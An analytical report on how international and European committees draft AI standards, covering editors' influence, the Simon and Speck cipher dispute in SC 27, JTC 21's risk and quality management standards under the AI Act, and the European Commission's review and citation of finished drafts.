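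Revision could also become rarer. From May 2027, committees will give each document a "stability date" and expect it to stay unchanged until then. The first date can be up to five years away, and each later confirmation can add up to 12 years. A standard published in 2027 could therefore stay unchanged until 2032, or until 2044 if the committee then confirmed it. Anyone who wanted it revised sooner would have to persuade the committee to reopen it.

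### What a project editor can decide

A project leader manages the work and usually leads the discussion in the working group. The committee may also appoint a project editor, who keeps the draft and adds the agreed changes. If it doesn't, the leader does both jobs.

Editors have little formal power. The rules require them to set aside their national position and follow the group's instructions, and they can't overrule the group on a comment. The chair, in consultation with others, decides whether there is consensus and whether the draft moves to the next stage.

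In the joint ISO and IEC committees, the editor has generally proposed wording and suggested how to answer each comment. Experts with no strong view will probably let the editor's wording stand, and those who disagree have to argue for changing it. The editor can also influence which questions the group discusses. The post is therefore valuable to a small organisation, although holding it is not evidence of influence.

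### What 50 standards experts said

Committees publish little about who proposed or drafted a standard, so researchers have to ask the people involved. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by Roberts and Ziosi, reports 50 interviews with AI standards experts. Some wrote standards at established bodies, some worked for competing organisations such as industry consortia, and others used standards in government or business. Roberts and Ziosi chose this mix to offset the interest that standards writers have in their own institution's success. The interviews focused on fairness and bias in large language models.

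SC 42 has 45 participating and 25 observing countries, and one interviewee called AI the most diverse standards process they had worked on. But interviewees also said that small firms, civil society groups and countries in the Global South were underrepresented, and that members from the Global South often abstained. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process.

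Several interviewees said some large technology companies have great influence. A multinational can place employees on the mirror committees of several countries and so affect several national votes. Other AI developers, including OpenAI, were reportedly almost absent because they had no tradition of standards work and preferred faster-moving organisations.

Interviewees also doubted that projects lasting 18 to 36 months could keep up with language models. Some thought that efforts to include more people had slowed the work further, because newcomers who could attend only some meetings reopened questions that the group had almost settled. ISO's new 36-month limit should end the longest delays, but it does not make ordinary projects faster.

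The interviewees were also divided over whether technical committees should handle questions of value. Committees expect people to argue on technical grounds, while fairness depends partly on law and morals. In the United States, the "four-fifths rule" treats it as a possible sign of discrimination if a group's selection rate is below 80% of the most favoured group's. One interviewee said it would be illegal in the UK to deploy a system built to a standard that followed this rule. ISO and IEC have sometimes avoided such disputes by redefining the issue. For example, one of their technical reports treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness.

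Roberts and Ziosi conclude that ISO and IEC should standardise well-understood practices in general terms and leave detailed, fast-changing tests to AI safety institutes and industry consortia. Their evidence that standardisation is slow is convincing because it rests partly on published timetables. Their claims about large companies' influence are weaker, because the paper attributes them to "some" or "multiple" interviewees without giving numbers and does not compare drafts to see what those companies changed. Roberts and Ziosi do not claim that their case, which concerns fairness, represents all AI standards. Fairness is unusually contested, and a committee may find it easier to agree on how to report a robustness test.

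### A small non-profit in SC 42

ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, a Technical Specification in preparation, comes close to the division of labour that Roberts and Ziosi recommend. It will cover how to assess systems that generate text from text prompts, including their safety. Its main methods are benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers write prompts meant to make a system fail.

BSI, the British national body, invited public comments on the proposal on its page *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*. According to that page, the project was proposed because companies and governments test these systems inconsistently, which makes their results hard to compare. The proposal draws on the practice of government AI safety institutes, but it avoids figures such as a minimum number of prompts. It also leaves out attacks that don't work through prompts, such as corrupting a model's training data.

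The editor is James Gealy of SaferAI, a small French non-profit that models AI risks. Gealy spent 15 years testing and operating spacecraft, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), the announcement of a podcast interview. AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy* confirms that Gealy is the editor and adds that he co-leads a European standard on risk management.

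It is too early to tell whether SaferAI has changed any requirement, and the case does not yet reach level 1 on the five-level scale of evidence. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German entry for the project, lists the project's start date as 12 September 2025 and assigns the work to a joint group of SC 42 and the software engineering subcommittee. In mid-2026 ISO still listed the project at stage 20.00, the start of the working-draft stage, with a note that a working group had prepared a draft. That draft is not public. BSI's page gives the scope but names no author, so it doesn't show what Gealy contributed.

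Other organisations are contributing to the same text, including MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that builds AI benchmarks and has a liaison with ISO and IEC's AI committees. MLCommons reports that two earlier documents in the series, ISO/IEC 42119-2 and 42119-3, cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. These citations do not require anyone to run the benchmarks.

If the 36 months run from September 2025, the specification must reach its ballot by September 2028, and Technical Specifications are not eligible for the extension. The committee may skip the committee draft, so a researcher with evidence about red teaming would do best to submit it to the working group now, through an appointed expert or a liaison.

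Gealy also leads a preliminary work item in SC 42 on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. The item was new in May 2026 and is not yet an approved project. It will become one only if it passes the ballot on new proposals, and it will lapse if it does not reach that stage in time. Its scope is still open, while the subject of the testing specification is already fixed, so evidence that existing standards miss a serious risk could matter more here.

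### How SC 27 rejected two NSA ciphers

One completed case comes from SC 27, the ISO and IEC subcommittee for information security. In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for devices with little computing power. According to the NSA, the US national body proposed them in late 2014 for an international standard on lightweight encryption. Two of the ciphers' NSA designers became the project's editors. Most of the detail about the meetings comes from cryptographers who took part and opposed the ciphers, so the editors' side is less well recorded.

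Academic cryptographers on several national delegations wanted a design rationale, in which designers explain which attacks they tried and why they think a cipher is secure. The NSA had not published one. In their first call for views, the editors had asked whether the ciphers belonged in the standard, and Norway and Germany had said no. The editors left that question out of the next call. When experts again raised doubts about security in 2016, the editors replied that the decision to include the ciphers "has already been made".

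The first formal ballot, which closed in February 2017, let national bodies back the critics' arguments with votes. Many of those that voted no cited the missing rationale.

| Ballot | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65.2% |
| Second, later in 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68.2% |
| Third, early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 63.6% |

In the first ballot, 15 national bodies voted in favour, eight objected and 26 abstained. Since abstentions don't count, the eight objections were enough to hold up the project, which would have passed with seven. Many national bodies lack the expertise to judge such proposals and abstain or approve by default.

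The editors then made concessions. Having already dropped the versions that encrypt data in 48-bit blocks, they dropped every other version with blocks smaller than 128 bits, which critics considered unsafe. They also produced a design rationale, but the critics found new evidence in it.

Ciphers like these repeat a simple scrambling step, called a round, many times, and analysts usually start by breaking versions with fewer rounds. The security margin is the share of rounds that known attacks don't reach. If a cipher has 40 rounds and the best attack breaks 30, its margin is 25%. In its paper, the NSA claimed margins averaging about 30% and always above 25%. The experts combined other figures in the same paper and got margins between 12.5% and 27.8% for all but the smallest version of Simon, and at most 18.2% for Speck. The designers halved one of the figures for Simon and replied that the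 experts had mistaken a very cautious upper bound for an estimate.

The second ballot narrowly passed the two-thirds mark, enough for the committee to treat the result as consensus. At the next meeting, the editors refused to say whether the NSA knew of attacks that academics had not found. The working group decided that sustained opposition remained and called a third ballot, in which support fell below two-thirds again. In April 2018, eight of the 16 countries at the group's meeting voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue and four abstained. SC 27 confirmed the cancellation.

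Nobody had broken the full Simon and Speck ciphers, and the NSA attested that it knew of no way to exploit them. The critics succeeded with less proof than the critics of Dual_EC had in 2007, largely because the ciphers were not yet in the standard. Adding them required two-thirds support, so the critics only had to keep enough countries unconvinced.

The Dual_EC affair may also have helped the critics. Experts raised the NSA's role in it during the meetings, and the evidence can't show how many countries would have accepted the same thin rationale from a designer they trusted. Still, the working group's written reasons for cancelling were that the ciphers' security was not sufficiently understood and that the designers had refused to disclose more. The cryptographers had made both complaints, so the case reaches level 4 on the scale, though the credit belongs to the experts as a group.

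The decision bound only SC 27. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* reports that in November 2018 ISO published standards for using both ciphers in radio-frequency identification tags. Cryptographers would have had to win the argument again in a second committee to keep the ciphers out of those standards.

### When a national body adopts a comment

A good comment identifies a fault, supports the claim with evidence and proposes wording that fits the draft. Experts can present such a comment in a working group, but they have no vote, so they can succeed only by persuading the group. A national body that adopts the comment can give it as a reason for voting no, and the committee then has to address that country's objection.

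Forwarding a comment is a much weaker commitment. Graz and Hauert (2019), in *Translating Technical Diplomacy*, describe a project they ran in Switzerland from 2010 to 2014 to bring consumer associations, trade unions and environmental groups into ISO's work on nanotechnology and tourism. The project submitted more than 150 comments and drafting recommendations, and the Swiss mirror committee always forwarded them unchanged. Graz and Hauert still found that the groups had limited influence on the standards.

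Some refusals had little to do with the quality of the comments. Consumer associations objected to a definition of nanomaterials that depended on whether the producer had intended to make them, because consumers cared whether a product contained them. ISO's experts refused to change it because earlier ISO documents already used the idea of intention. The objection might have succeeded if the associations had raised it while the first of those documents was a working draft. In tourism, the hospitality industry resisted requirements for environmentally friendly accommodation until the working group settled for guidelines.

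A researcher who wants a country's vote, and not just a comment passed on by its mirror committee, therefore needs the committee's other members, often companies, to care enough about the point to oppose the whole draft over it. Winning their support is easier when the fault would affect them too, as an unreliable cipher would. A researcher also needs less support when few members turn up. In one ballot the Swiss project was the only voting member of its mirror committee, so its vote became Switzerland's and counted as much as any other country's.

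## Drafting Europe's AI standards in committee

JTC 21, the European committee for AI standards, works much as SC 42 does, but its main standards have to support particular articles of the AI Act, and the Commission sets the deadlines. Those deadlines affected which contributions got into two of the standards. EN 18286, on quality management, is finished. The standard on risk management, prEN 18228, was still in development in October 2026. ("prEN" marks a draft European standard.)

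Because JTC 21's working drafts are confidential, the fullest public record of its work is a newsletter that the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps produce for the committee's task group on inclusiveness. ETUC is the Annex III organisation for workers, so it takes part in the events it reports. The newsletter is good on dates and numbers, but it seldom records who argued for what.

### A risk catalogue with room for outsiders

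Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to identify, estimate and reduce the systems' risks. The risk management standard is meant to explain how. After a full-day meeting in Berlin in April 2024, the working group was close to agreeing on the standard's table of contents, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024).

The plan included an annex, provisionally titled "Risk Catalogue", that would list sources of AI risk, the harm each could cause and measures that might reduce it. The annex could have carried some legal weight, because the Act expects providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art" and the catalogue was supposed to describe it. A provider that overlooked a listed risk would have found it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen it.

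The working group was filling the catalogue partly from PLOT4ai, a free library of AI threats that Isabel Barberá, a privacy engineer in the Netherlands, had designed. It also wanted new entries, and Koen Holtman, an expert from the Netherlands, wrote a style guide on how to phrase them in the language of standards. JTC 21's members could pass the guide to anyone, so people outside the committee could write an entry together without a copy of the confidential draft and ask a member to submit it.

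This would have suited the researcher with the robustness test in the earlier invented example. The entry might have named typos in job applications as the source of risk, rejection of qualified applicants as the harm, and testing on altered inputs as the measure.

AI safety organisations also had more direct access to the drafting. James Gealy of SaferAI, who edits SC 42's specification on assessing text-generating systems, co-leads the risk management project. ETUC's December 2025 newsletter reported that SaferAI staff attended JTC 21's November 2025 plenary as members of national delegations. No published document attributes particular wording to Gealy or SaferAI, so this doesn't show that they influenced the text.

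The project's leaders also presented the standard to people outside the committee. More than 350 people joined a public webinar in February 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Webinar*. In April, the project editors explained the standard's structure to selected civil society groups at an invitation-only workshop and heard their views, according to ETUC's June 2025 newsletter. The timing was good, because the working group sent its draft to a committee ballot soon afterwards, but ETUC does not report any change that followed. Renaud di Francesco, the experienced leader who chaired the task group responsible for the standard, had died suddenly at the end of 2024, according to ETUC's February 2025 newsletter.

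### How 1,300 comments pushed out the catalogue

In mid-2025 the working group put drafts of both standards to an internal ballot. The group received more than 1,300 comments on the risk management draft and more than 1,100 on the quality management draft, according to ETUC's September 2025 newsletter.

A working group can't debate that many comments one by one, so the project editor proposes an answer to each and circulates a revised draft. A commenter who dislikes the answer can file a reconsideration request, and the group spends its meetings on those requests. The risk management draft drew more than 400 of them, about three for every ten comments. The editor's first answer will usually stand unless somebody contests it, so a small organisation has to track its comment after submitting it.

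The time allowed for requesting reconsideration can be very short. For another AI Act standard, on logging, transparency and human oversight, the editor's answers went out in December 2025. JTC 21 accepted reconsideration requests until 4 January and reviewed them on 7 and 9 January, according to ETUC's February 2026 newsletter. An organisation that closed for Christmas could easily have missed the deadline.

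By September 2025 the committee had decided to move the catalogue from the risk management standard into a separate document. According to ETUC's December account, the working group had set the contributions aside to finish the main standard sooner, and planned to return to them in 2026. Even good entries were left out of the standard because the committee was late. ETUC does not suggest that anyone had found fault with them.

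Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists a planned technical report called "AI Risks - Check List for AI Risks Management", which is probably the catalogue's successor. A technical report cannot set requirements, so a provider could ignore it and still follow the standard in full.

The working group finished the main draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission for assessment. The public enquiry opened on 7 May 2026. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue page that reproduces part of the draft, gives 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date.

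### What survived in the risk management draft

The enquiry draft is 71 pages long. The table compares it with the 2024 plans and with an older statement of the standard's scope, which iTeh Standards still displays in Slovenian.

| Subject | Plan or earlier text | Enquiry draft, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk catalogue | An annex of risk sources, harms and measures | No catalogue; Annex A gives five pages of example hazards and harms |
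| Methods from medical devices | The working group expected to reuse them | Several definitions come from medical-device documents |
| Intended users | Organisations and people that provide, use or are affected by AI products | Organisations that provide AI systems |

Annex A may contain some of the catalogue's material, since both were meant to connect sources of risk with harms. But the annex's title doesn't mention measures, and the annex is "informative", so providers don't have to follow it. The draft's table of contents doesn't show where the examples came from. The evidence that PLOT4ai or any outside contributor shaped the examples is below level 1 on the five-level scale, because it doesn't identify any text that changed in response to their input.

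Other annexes seem to have moved or disappeared late in the drafting. In October 2025 the draft of EN 18286 referred readers to Annex F of the risk management standard for more on fundamental rights. By May 2026 that subject was in Annex C, and the risk management standard had no lettered annex after E except the one that links it to the Act. The working group had reviewed the annexes between those dates. An outside contributor therefore had to worry about where the group would put a contribution as well as whether it would accept it.

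The draft kept much more of the medical-device approach. It takes its definition of a "risk management file" from the risk management standard for medical devices, and its definitions of risk management and severity from an ISO guide for the same field. Those documents already had the form and vocabulary of a standard, which helps when a committee is short of time.

JTC 21 did have to adapt the older concepts from product safety, where a hazard is a potential source of harm and a hazardous situation is one in which people are exposed to a hazard. The draft extends "harm" beyond injury to include interference with fundamental rights, even where the victim suffers no material loss. Suppose a hiring tool marks down applicants with gaps in their careers. The scoring is the hazard, and the hazardous situation arises when an employer uses the tool to screen applicants. The harm occurs when it unfairly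 excludes a woman returning from maternity leave. The Act itself covers risks to fundamental rights, so civil society groups' support for this extension does not show that they brought it about.

The change to the intended users is easier to document. In December 2025 the working group was reviewing the scope to clarify which organisations the standard applied to. The new scope covers only providers, so a company that uses somebody else's hiring tool is no longer an intended user. ETUC doesn't say who asked for this, so the change is level 1 evidence for any particular commenter.

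Two passages in the draft limit the effect a new safety finding can have. The first requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable but doesn't set acceptable levels itself, so a researcher who wants a maximum failure rate for every hiring tool would have trouble fitting it into the standard. The second defines the state of the art as based on "consolidated findings", and the committee added a note that this does not necessarily include "the latest scientific research still in an experimental stage". A provider could cite that note to justify ignoring a test that only one laboratory has used, though the argument would be much weaker if other laboratories had replicated the results.

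### The trade unions and the quality management standard

EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. ETUC's task force on AI standards met on 13 June 2025, reviewed the drafts of both standards and sent the working group consolidated comments. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* describes the unions' aims as meeting workers' needs and upholding strong safeguards, but does not list the changes they proposed.

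The working group agreed unanimously on a revised text on 14 October, according to ETUC's November 2025 newsletter. The public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. Adam Leon Smith explained at the time in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that national bodies voted and that 17 partner and liaison organisations could also comment.

The October draft contains several passages that a trade union might welcome. One annex covers consulting interested parties about fundamental rights, and the definition of an interested party includes people affected by the AI system. The definition's notes also mention regulators and bodies that enforce fundamental rights, but not trade unions or works councils. These passages fit the unions' stated aims, but the June draft is confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it already contained them. Other groups could also claim credit for them.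 CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* says that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed "from the beginning".

The draft failed its enquiry even though the working group's experts had agreed unanimously. Too few national bodies voted in favour, and the draft also fell short on a second count that weights countries by population. The experts did not speak for their national bodies, so their agreement did not guarantee the votes. ETUC does not report which countries voted against the draft or why.

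The enquiry also produced 1,288 comments. The project editor proposed an answer to each, and the working group scheduled five days in London, from 2 to 6 March, for reconsideration requests. Discussing every comment in five eight-hour days would have left less than two minutes for each.

After the Commission's review, the revised text went to a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* reported this stage, and the vote closed on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards. Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's adoption to 12 July. iTeh Standards shows the approved scope beside the October draft.

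| | Enquiry draft, October 2025 | Approved scope, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the requirements cover | Defining, implementing, maintaining and improving a quality management system | Defining, implementing and maintaining one |
| Intended users | Organisations that provide AI systems | Primarily organisations that place high-risk systems on the market or put them into service |

ETUC described the summer 2025 draft as already limiting the standard to providers of high-risk systems. The limit was absent from the October draft and returned in 2026 with the word "primarily". Deleting "improving" from the scope may matter less than it seems, because a scope only describes a standard's requirements.

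Neither change is an obvious response to what the unions wanted. Both could have come from the enquiry comments, the Commission's review or the editor, so the evidence that the enquiry comments caused them is level 1. Without the June draft, even that comparison isn't possible for the unions' June comments.

In Germany, DIN (2026) opened the draft to public comment on 20 February, four weeks after the European enquiry had closed, and accepted comments until 20 April, six weeks after the London meeting had ended. A German researcher who waited for DIN's notice could probably influence little beyond Germany's formal vote. In December, ETUC had warned of the opposite problem, that some countries close their consultations before the European deadline.

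### The emergency measures of October 2025

CEN and CENELEC had started to clear JTC 21's schedule before the quality management enquiry opened. On 30 September 2025 their Technical Board, which oversees the standards programme, postponed all new projects not directly linked to the Commission's request. The pause lasts until the working groups have dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards.

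Two weeks later, at a meeting on 14–16 October, the CEN and CENELEC boards adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to make the AI Act standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The boards asked JTC 21 to have small groups of "already-active experts" finish six of the most delayed drafts, which would then go to the working groups for information and final comments. The boards also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard without a formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive.

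CENELEC committees could already skip the formal vote if they had accepted no technical changes, but the treatment of comments has changed. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, if a standard skips the vote, JTC 21 will address the enquiry comments in the next version, which it will start preparing immediately after publication.

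This greatly reduces what a public comment can do. Suppose a national body votes yes on a draft and attaches a researcher's evidence that one of its tests misses a serious failure. If the draft passes, CEN and CENELEC can publish it with the faulty test, and the evidence then can't affect the standard until the next version. If enough countries vote no, the committee has to revise the text first, as it did with EN 18286. To get the fault corrected in the first edition, a researcher therefore has to persuade a national body to oppose the whole draft or reach the working group before the enquiry begins.

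The drafting groups created a similar barrier earlier in the process, because experts who were not already active in October 2025 could not join them, however relevant their knowledge. Other members of JTC 21 would see the text when it was nearly finished and have one more chance to comment.

ETUC reported in November that some experts in the working groups had "expressed concerns", and that the committee's chair had worked with the working group convenors and project leaders on an implementation plan that took those concerns into account. ETUC did not name the experts or describe their arguments or the plan. JTC 21's own task group reviews the newsletter, so this account may understate the disagreement.

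CEN and CENELEC defended the package as exceptional and temporary. They said they had consulted the Annex III organisations, that each working group would still see its drafts, and that the enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders. The Commission supported the measures, and at the November plenary its representatives attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise.

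This defence is reasonable for the drafting groups, because a few experienced people can often write a coherent text faster than a large meeting can. It is much weaker for the formal vote. Keeping the enquiry open to everyone does not answer the complaint that comments may no longer change the edition they are about. If the Commission was right about the shortage of expertise, limiting the drafting groups to existing members also did nothing to reduce it.

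In the summer of 2025, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency and inclusiveness when it adopts AI standards. In a later letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that the Commission's reply of February 2026 had clarified several aspects of its role. Her inquiry concerns the Commission's conduct and is not a ruling on the boards' decision.

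As of late October 2026, no standard that the Commission requested for the AI Act had been published under the shortcut. EN 18286 could not use it because its enquiry failed, and the European Parliament reported that the others were still in development. The risk management standard could still use the shortcut if its enquiry succeeded.

CEN and CENELEC did not name the six standards that went to the small drafting groups. EN 18286 was presumably not among them, since its working group had agreed on a text as the boards' meeting began. In December, teams were redrafting the cybersecurity standard and had restarted work on the one for conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system complies with the Act. ETUC did not say whether these teams were the groups the boards had asked for.

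### What committee members told a doctoral researcher

Mélanie Gornet interviewed JTC 21 experts for a doctoral thesis at Télécom Paris. Gornet (2025) reports in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* that experts from large companies tend to work in teams. Academics and people from civil society were often frustrated because they struggled to find the time and money for standards work.

JTC 21's handling of comments makes teamwork especially valuable. When an editor answers more than 1,000 comments at once, a company can split the work of reviewing the answers among several employees, while an academic working alone has only a few weeks to read the revised draft, find the answers that matter and contest them. Gornet's interviews record how people experienced the process but not which of their proposals succeeded, so they don't show whether this advantage changed the text.

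The interviews also revealed confusion about the subject matter. Many of the experts were technical specialists, yet the Act required them to deal with ethics and fundamental rights while under pressure to finish quickly. Gornet argues that standards bodies avoid difficult choices about values by keeping their texts general. The thesis warned that JTC 21's "trustworthiness framework", which the committee has since split into two standards, might largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements.

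The risk management draft only partly supports this. It leaves each provider to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is the hardest value judgment in the subject. But it also goes well beyond restating principles, with detailed sections on test plans, testing in real-world conditions and the order in which providers should consider risk controls.

Gornet recommends writing standards for particular uses of AI, so that the requirements can be more specific. These standards could set limits on errors, which is hard to do in a general standard. But Europe would need many more standards, and JTC 21 was already struggling to finish a small number of general ones.

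Gornet last updated the thesis in March 2025, before the internal ballots and the October measures. It therefore describes the committee before the time pressure was at its worst, and the difficulties it reports may have grown since.

### The postponement of the high-risk rules

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline. The Commission updated its request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, which CEN and CENELEC also missed.

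Part of the delay arose because the Commission had written its request for the standards before the AI Act was final. In late 2024 it was drafting an amendment to link the request to the Act's actual articles. ETUC's December 2024 newsletter reported that the amendment would also resolve difficulties met in drafting the standards, including one over a definition. The drafters could therefore still influence the request more than a year after the Commission had issued it.

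Because the standards were late, companies risked having only the Act's text to work from. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws were due a year later.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to make the high-risk rules apply only once standards and other support were available. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the Council and Parliament adopted on 29 May 2026, set fixed dates. Most high-risk systems must comply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI inside regulated products, the date moved by a year to 2 August 2028. The regulation cites the missing standards as one reason for the delay.

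The regulation came too late to reopen either draft. The enquiry on risk management had begun three weeks earlier, and the formal vote on EN 18286 closed two weeks later. The Commission's proposal had been public since November, but in December ETUC reported that people expected it to have no significant effect on JTC 21's work. The working group finished its risk management draft that month without restoring the catalogue.

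The postponement weakens the case for the shortcut. EN 18286 went from the end of its enquiry to the end of its formal vote in less than five months, even though the working group had to deal with 1,288 comments. If the risk management standard appears in March 2027 as planned, companies will have about eight months before most of the rules apply. The Commission will need some of that time to cite the standard, and companies will need some to prepare. But the legal date is no longer so close that JTC 21 must leave well-supported enquiry comments for a second edition.

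Outsiders had more opportunity to influence the standards that were furthest behind. JTC 21 circulated a working draft on bias in March 2026 and allowed five weeks for comments. ETUC proposed additional guidance on reducing bias during that time, before the public enquiry, when the working group could still change the text freely. This opportunity came from JTC 21's delay, not from the new regulation, which was still two months away.

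CEN-CENELEC reported that by 28 October 2026, after JTC 21's fifteenth plenary, ETUC was describing the work as in its "final stretch". The September 2025 pause still applies to any risk that none of the requested standards covers. A national body can propose a new project, but JTC 21 will not register it until the working groups have dealt with the remaining enquiry comments. The planned checklist of AI risks may be a quicker way to publish a finding about such a risk, though providers would be free to ignore it.

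## The European Commission's review of finished drafts

National standards bodies decide whether to publish a European standard, but the European Commission decides whether it has any legal effect under the AI Act. An outsider who loses an argument in JTC 21 can therefore try to persuade the Commission. The Commission has only limited power over the text. It can press the committee for changes, refuse to cite the finished standard, or cite it with exceptions.

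### The Commission's role during drafting

The Commission sets the subject of each standard in the standardisation request and then sends officials to observe the drafting. In February 2026, the Commission said in reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. Five worked in the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the AI Act. The observers attend meetings, explain the law to the experts and comment on drafts, but they do not vote or write the text.

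The Commission has often hired outside consultants to assess standards. Under that system, problems commonly surfaced so late that the Commission had to reject a standard or send it back for revision. For the AI Act, its own staff assess the standards with help from the Joint Research Centre.

The Commission also has a legal reason to check drafts carefully. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and said the Commission must subject their development to "detailed monitoring". The Commission says it keeps improving its reviews partly to avoid legal challenges. But it says it has no power over a standard's technical content if the standard matches the law and the committee followed the proper procedure. A submission to the Commission therefore carries more weight if it shows that a draft fails to meet the Act than if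 it proposes a better method.

### A checklist that technical evidence can address

Officials assess the drafts against a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN-CENELEC. The table lists the criteria the Commission described to the Ombudsman and gives invented examples of evidence that might count against a draft.

| What the checklist requires | Evidence against a draft |
|---|---|
| Requirements that are consistent with EU law | A provider can satisfy the draft while ignoring a risk that the Act covers |
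| No interpretation or unsuitable repetition of the law | Mostly a question for lawyers |
| Wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices | Competent testers read the same clause and run very different tests |
| Reproducible, appropriate tests that can show compliance objectively | Laboratories get different results, or products pass and then fail in use |
| Requirements on a product's design and properties, not on a company's competence or resources | A well-staffed company can satisfy the draft with an unreliable product |

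Suppose a draft requires providers to test robustness on "suitable altered inputs". A researcher asks four laboratories to apply that clause to the same hiring tool. One reports that accuracy fell by 3 percentage points and another reports 18, because they chose different alterations. This suggests that the clause leaves too much to the tester for the test to be reproducible. The AI Office could act on this finding without deciding whose method is best.

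Evidence that a 5-point limit would be safer than a 10-point limit is harder to use in this review, because these criteria give no reason to prefer the stricter limit unless the looser one conflicts with the Act.

The Commission seems to apply the checklist somewhat flexibly. The draft risk management standard lets each provider set its own criteria for acceptable risk, which arguably leaves room for arbitrary choices. JTC 21 sent that draft to the Commission for assessment and then put it to public enquiry, so the Commission presumably did not insist on fixed limits. The Commission also cited EN 18286, although that standard mainly covers a provider's internal procedures and so does not fit well with the criterion about product properties.

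### What the reviews changed

In the best-documented result, the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, as a way to meet Article 17 of the Act. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023. According to Adam Leon Smith, the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the final Act.

The Commission later told the Ombudsman that ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act differed fundamentally in their concept of risk and in the purpose of their management systems. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include the chance that a product loses money. The Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A company could therefore manage uncertainty about its own goals well and still neglect people its product might harm. A comparison of definitions and aims was enough for the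 Commission, which didn't need evidence that the standard worked badly in practice.

The effects of the Commission's February 2025 review are harder to trace. About a dozen officials checked every draft harmonised standard for the AI Act. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. In its published reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission did not specify which drafts had which problems, or whether the requirements were too detailed or too vague. JTC 21 split its trustworthiness framework into two standards, which would fit a complaint about structure, but this is at best level 1 evidence that the review caused the split.

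The cybersecurity standard is another uncertain case. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* shows that the draft was due to go to public enquiry on 27 August 2025 but was delayed until 7 May 2026. JTC 21 was redrafting it in December 2025. The Commission may have asked for the rewrite, but the dates alone don't show whether the objections came from the Commission or from the committee's own experts.

The Commission also changed when it reviews drafts. According to ETUC, Commission representatives confirmed at JTC 21's Copenhagen plenary in November 2025 that they would assess every requested standard before the public enquiry. The enquiry on EN 18286 had already begun, so the Commission reviewed that text afterwards. The risk management and cybersecurity drafts went to enquiry after this change.

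An early assessment makes it less likely that the public will spend months commenting on a draft the Commission then rejects. But officials also form their view of the draft before most outsiders can read it. By the time of the enquiry, the committee has a reason to keep any wording the Commission has accepted. ETUC also reported that JTC 21's new calendar set strict time limits for resolving comments, which makes major changes at that stage even harder.

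This matters most for standards that skip the formal vote, because companies will follow essentially the same text that the Commission assessed before the public saw it. A researcher who wants to influence that assessment has to send the AI Office evidence about a testing method in general, without knowing how the draft uses it.

### The first citation

According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission cited EN 18286 in October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, about three months after CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October.

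The citation gives providers a presumption of conformity only with Article 17, on quality management. Annex ZA of the standard shows which clauses correspond to which of the Act's requirements, so providers can see what the presumption covers.

EN 18286 was also a fairly easy case for a reviewer concerned with reproducible tests, because it mainly covers how a provider organises its work. Its citation is therefore weak evidence of how the Commission will judge standards on accuracy or robustness, where a flawed test could matter much more.

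If the Commission takes as long over the risk management standard, and CEN and CENELEC publish it on 30 March 2027 as planned, the citation would take effect in early July, leaving providers about five months before most of the high-risk rules apply. As that deadline approaches, the Commission may become more reluctant to refuse a standard over a fault that the next edition could correct.

### How outsiders can intervene

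Outsiders can write to the AI Office. The Commission says it has always been open to questions from civil society, and in January 2025 its staff met two representatives of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. But the Commission described no formal procedure for submitting evidence during its assessments and pointed stakeholders to the public enquiry instead. It does not publish an answer to each significant objection, as a US agency does when finalising a rule.

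This route may still help someone whose comment JTC 21 has postponed to the next edition. The researcher with the four laboratories could tell the AI Office that the published clause fails the criterion on reproducible tests. The Commission could then cite the standard but exclude that clause from the presumption of conformity. Companies could still use the test, but passing it would not give them that presumption.

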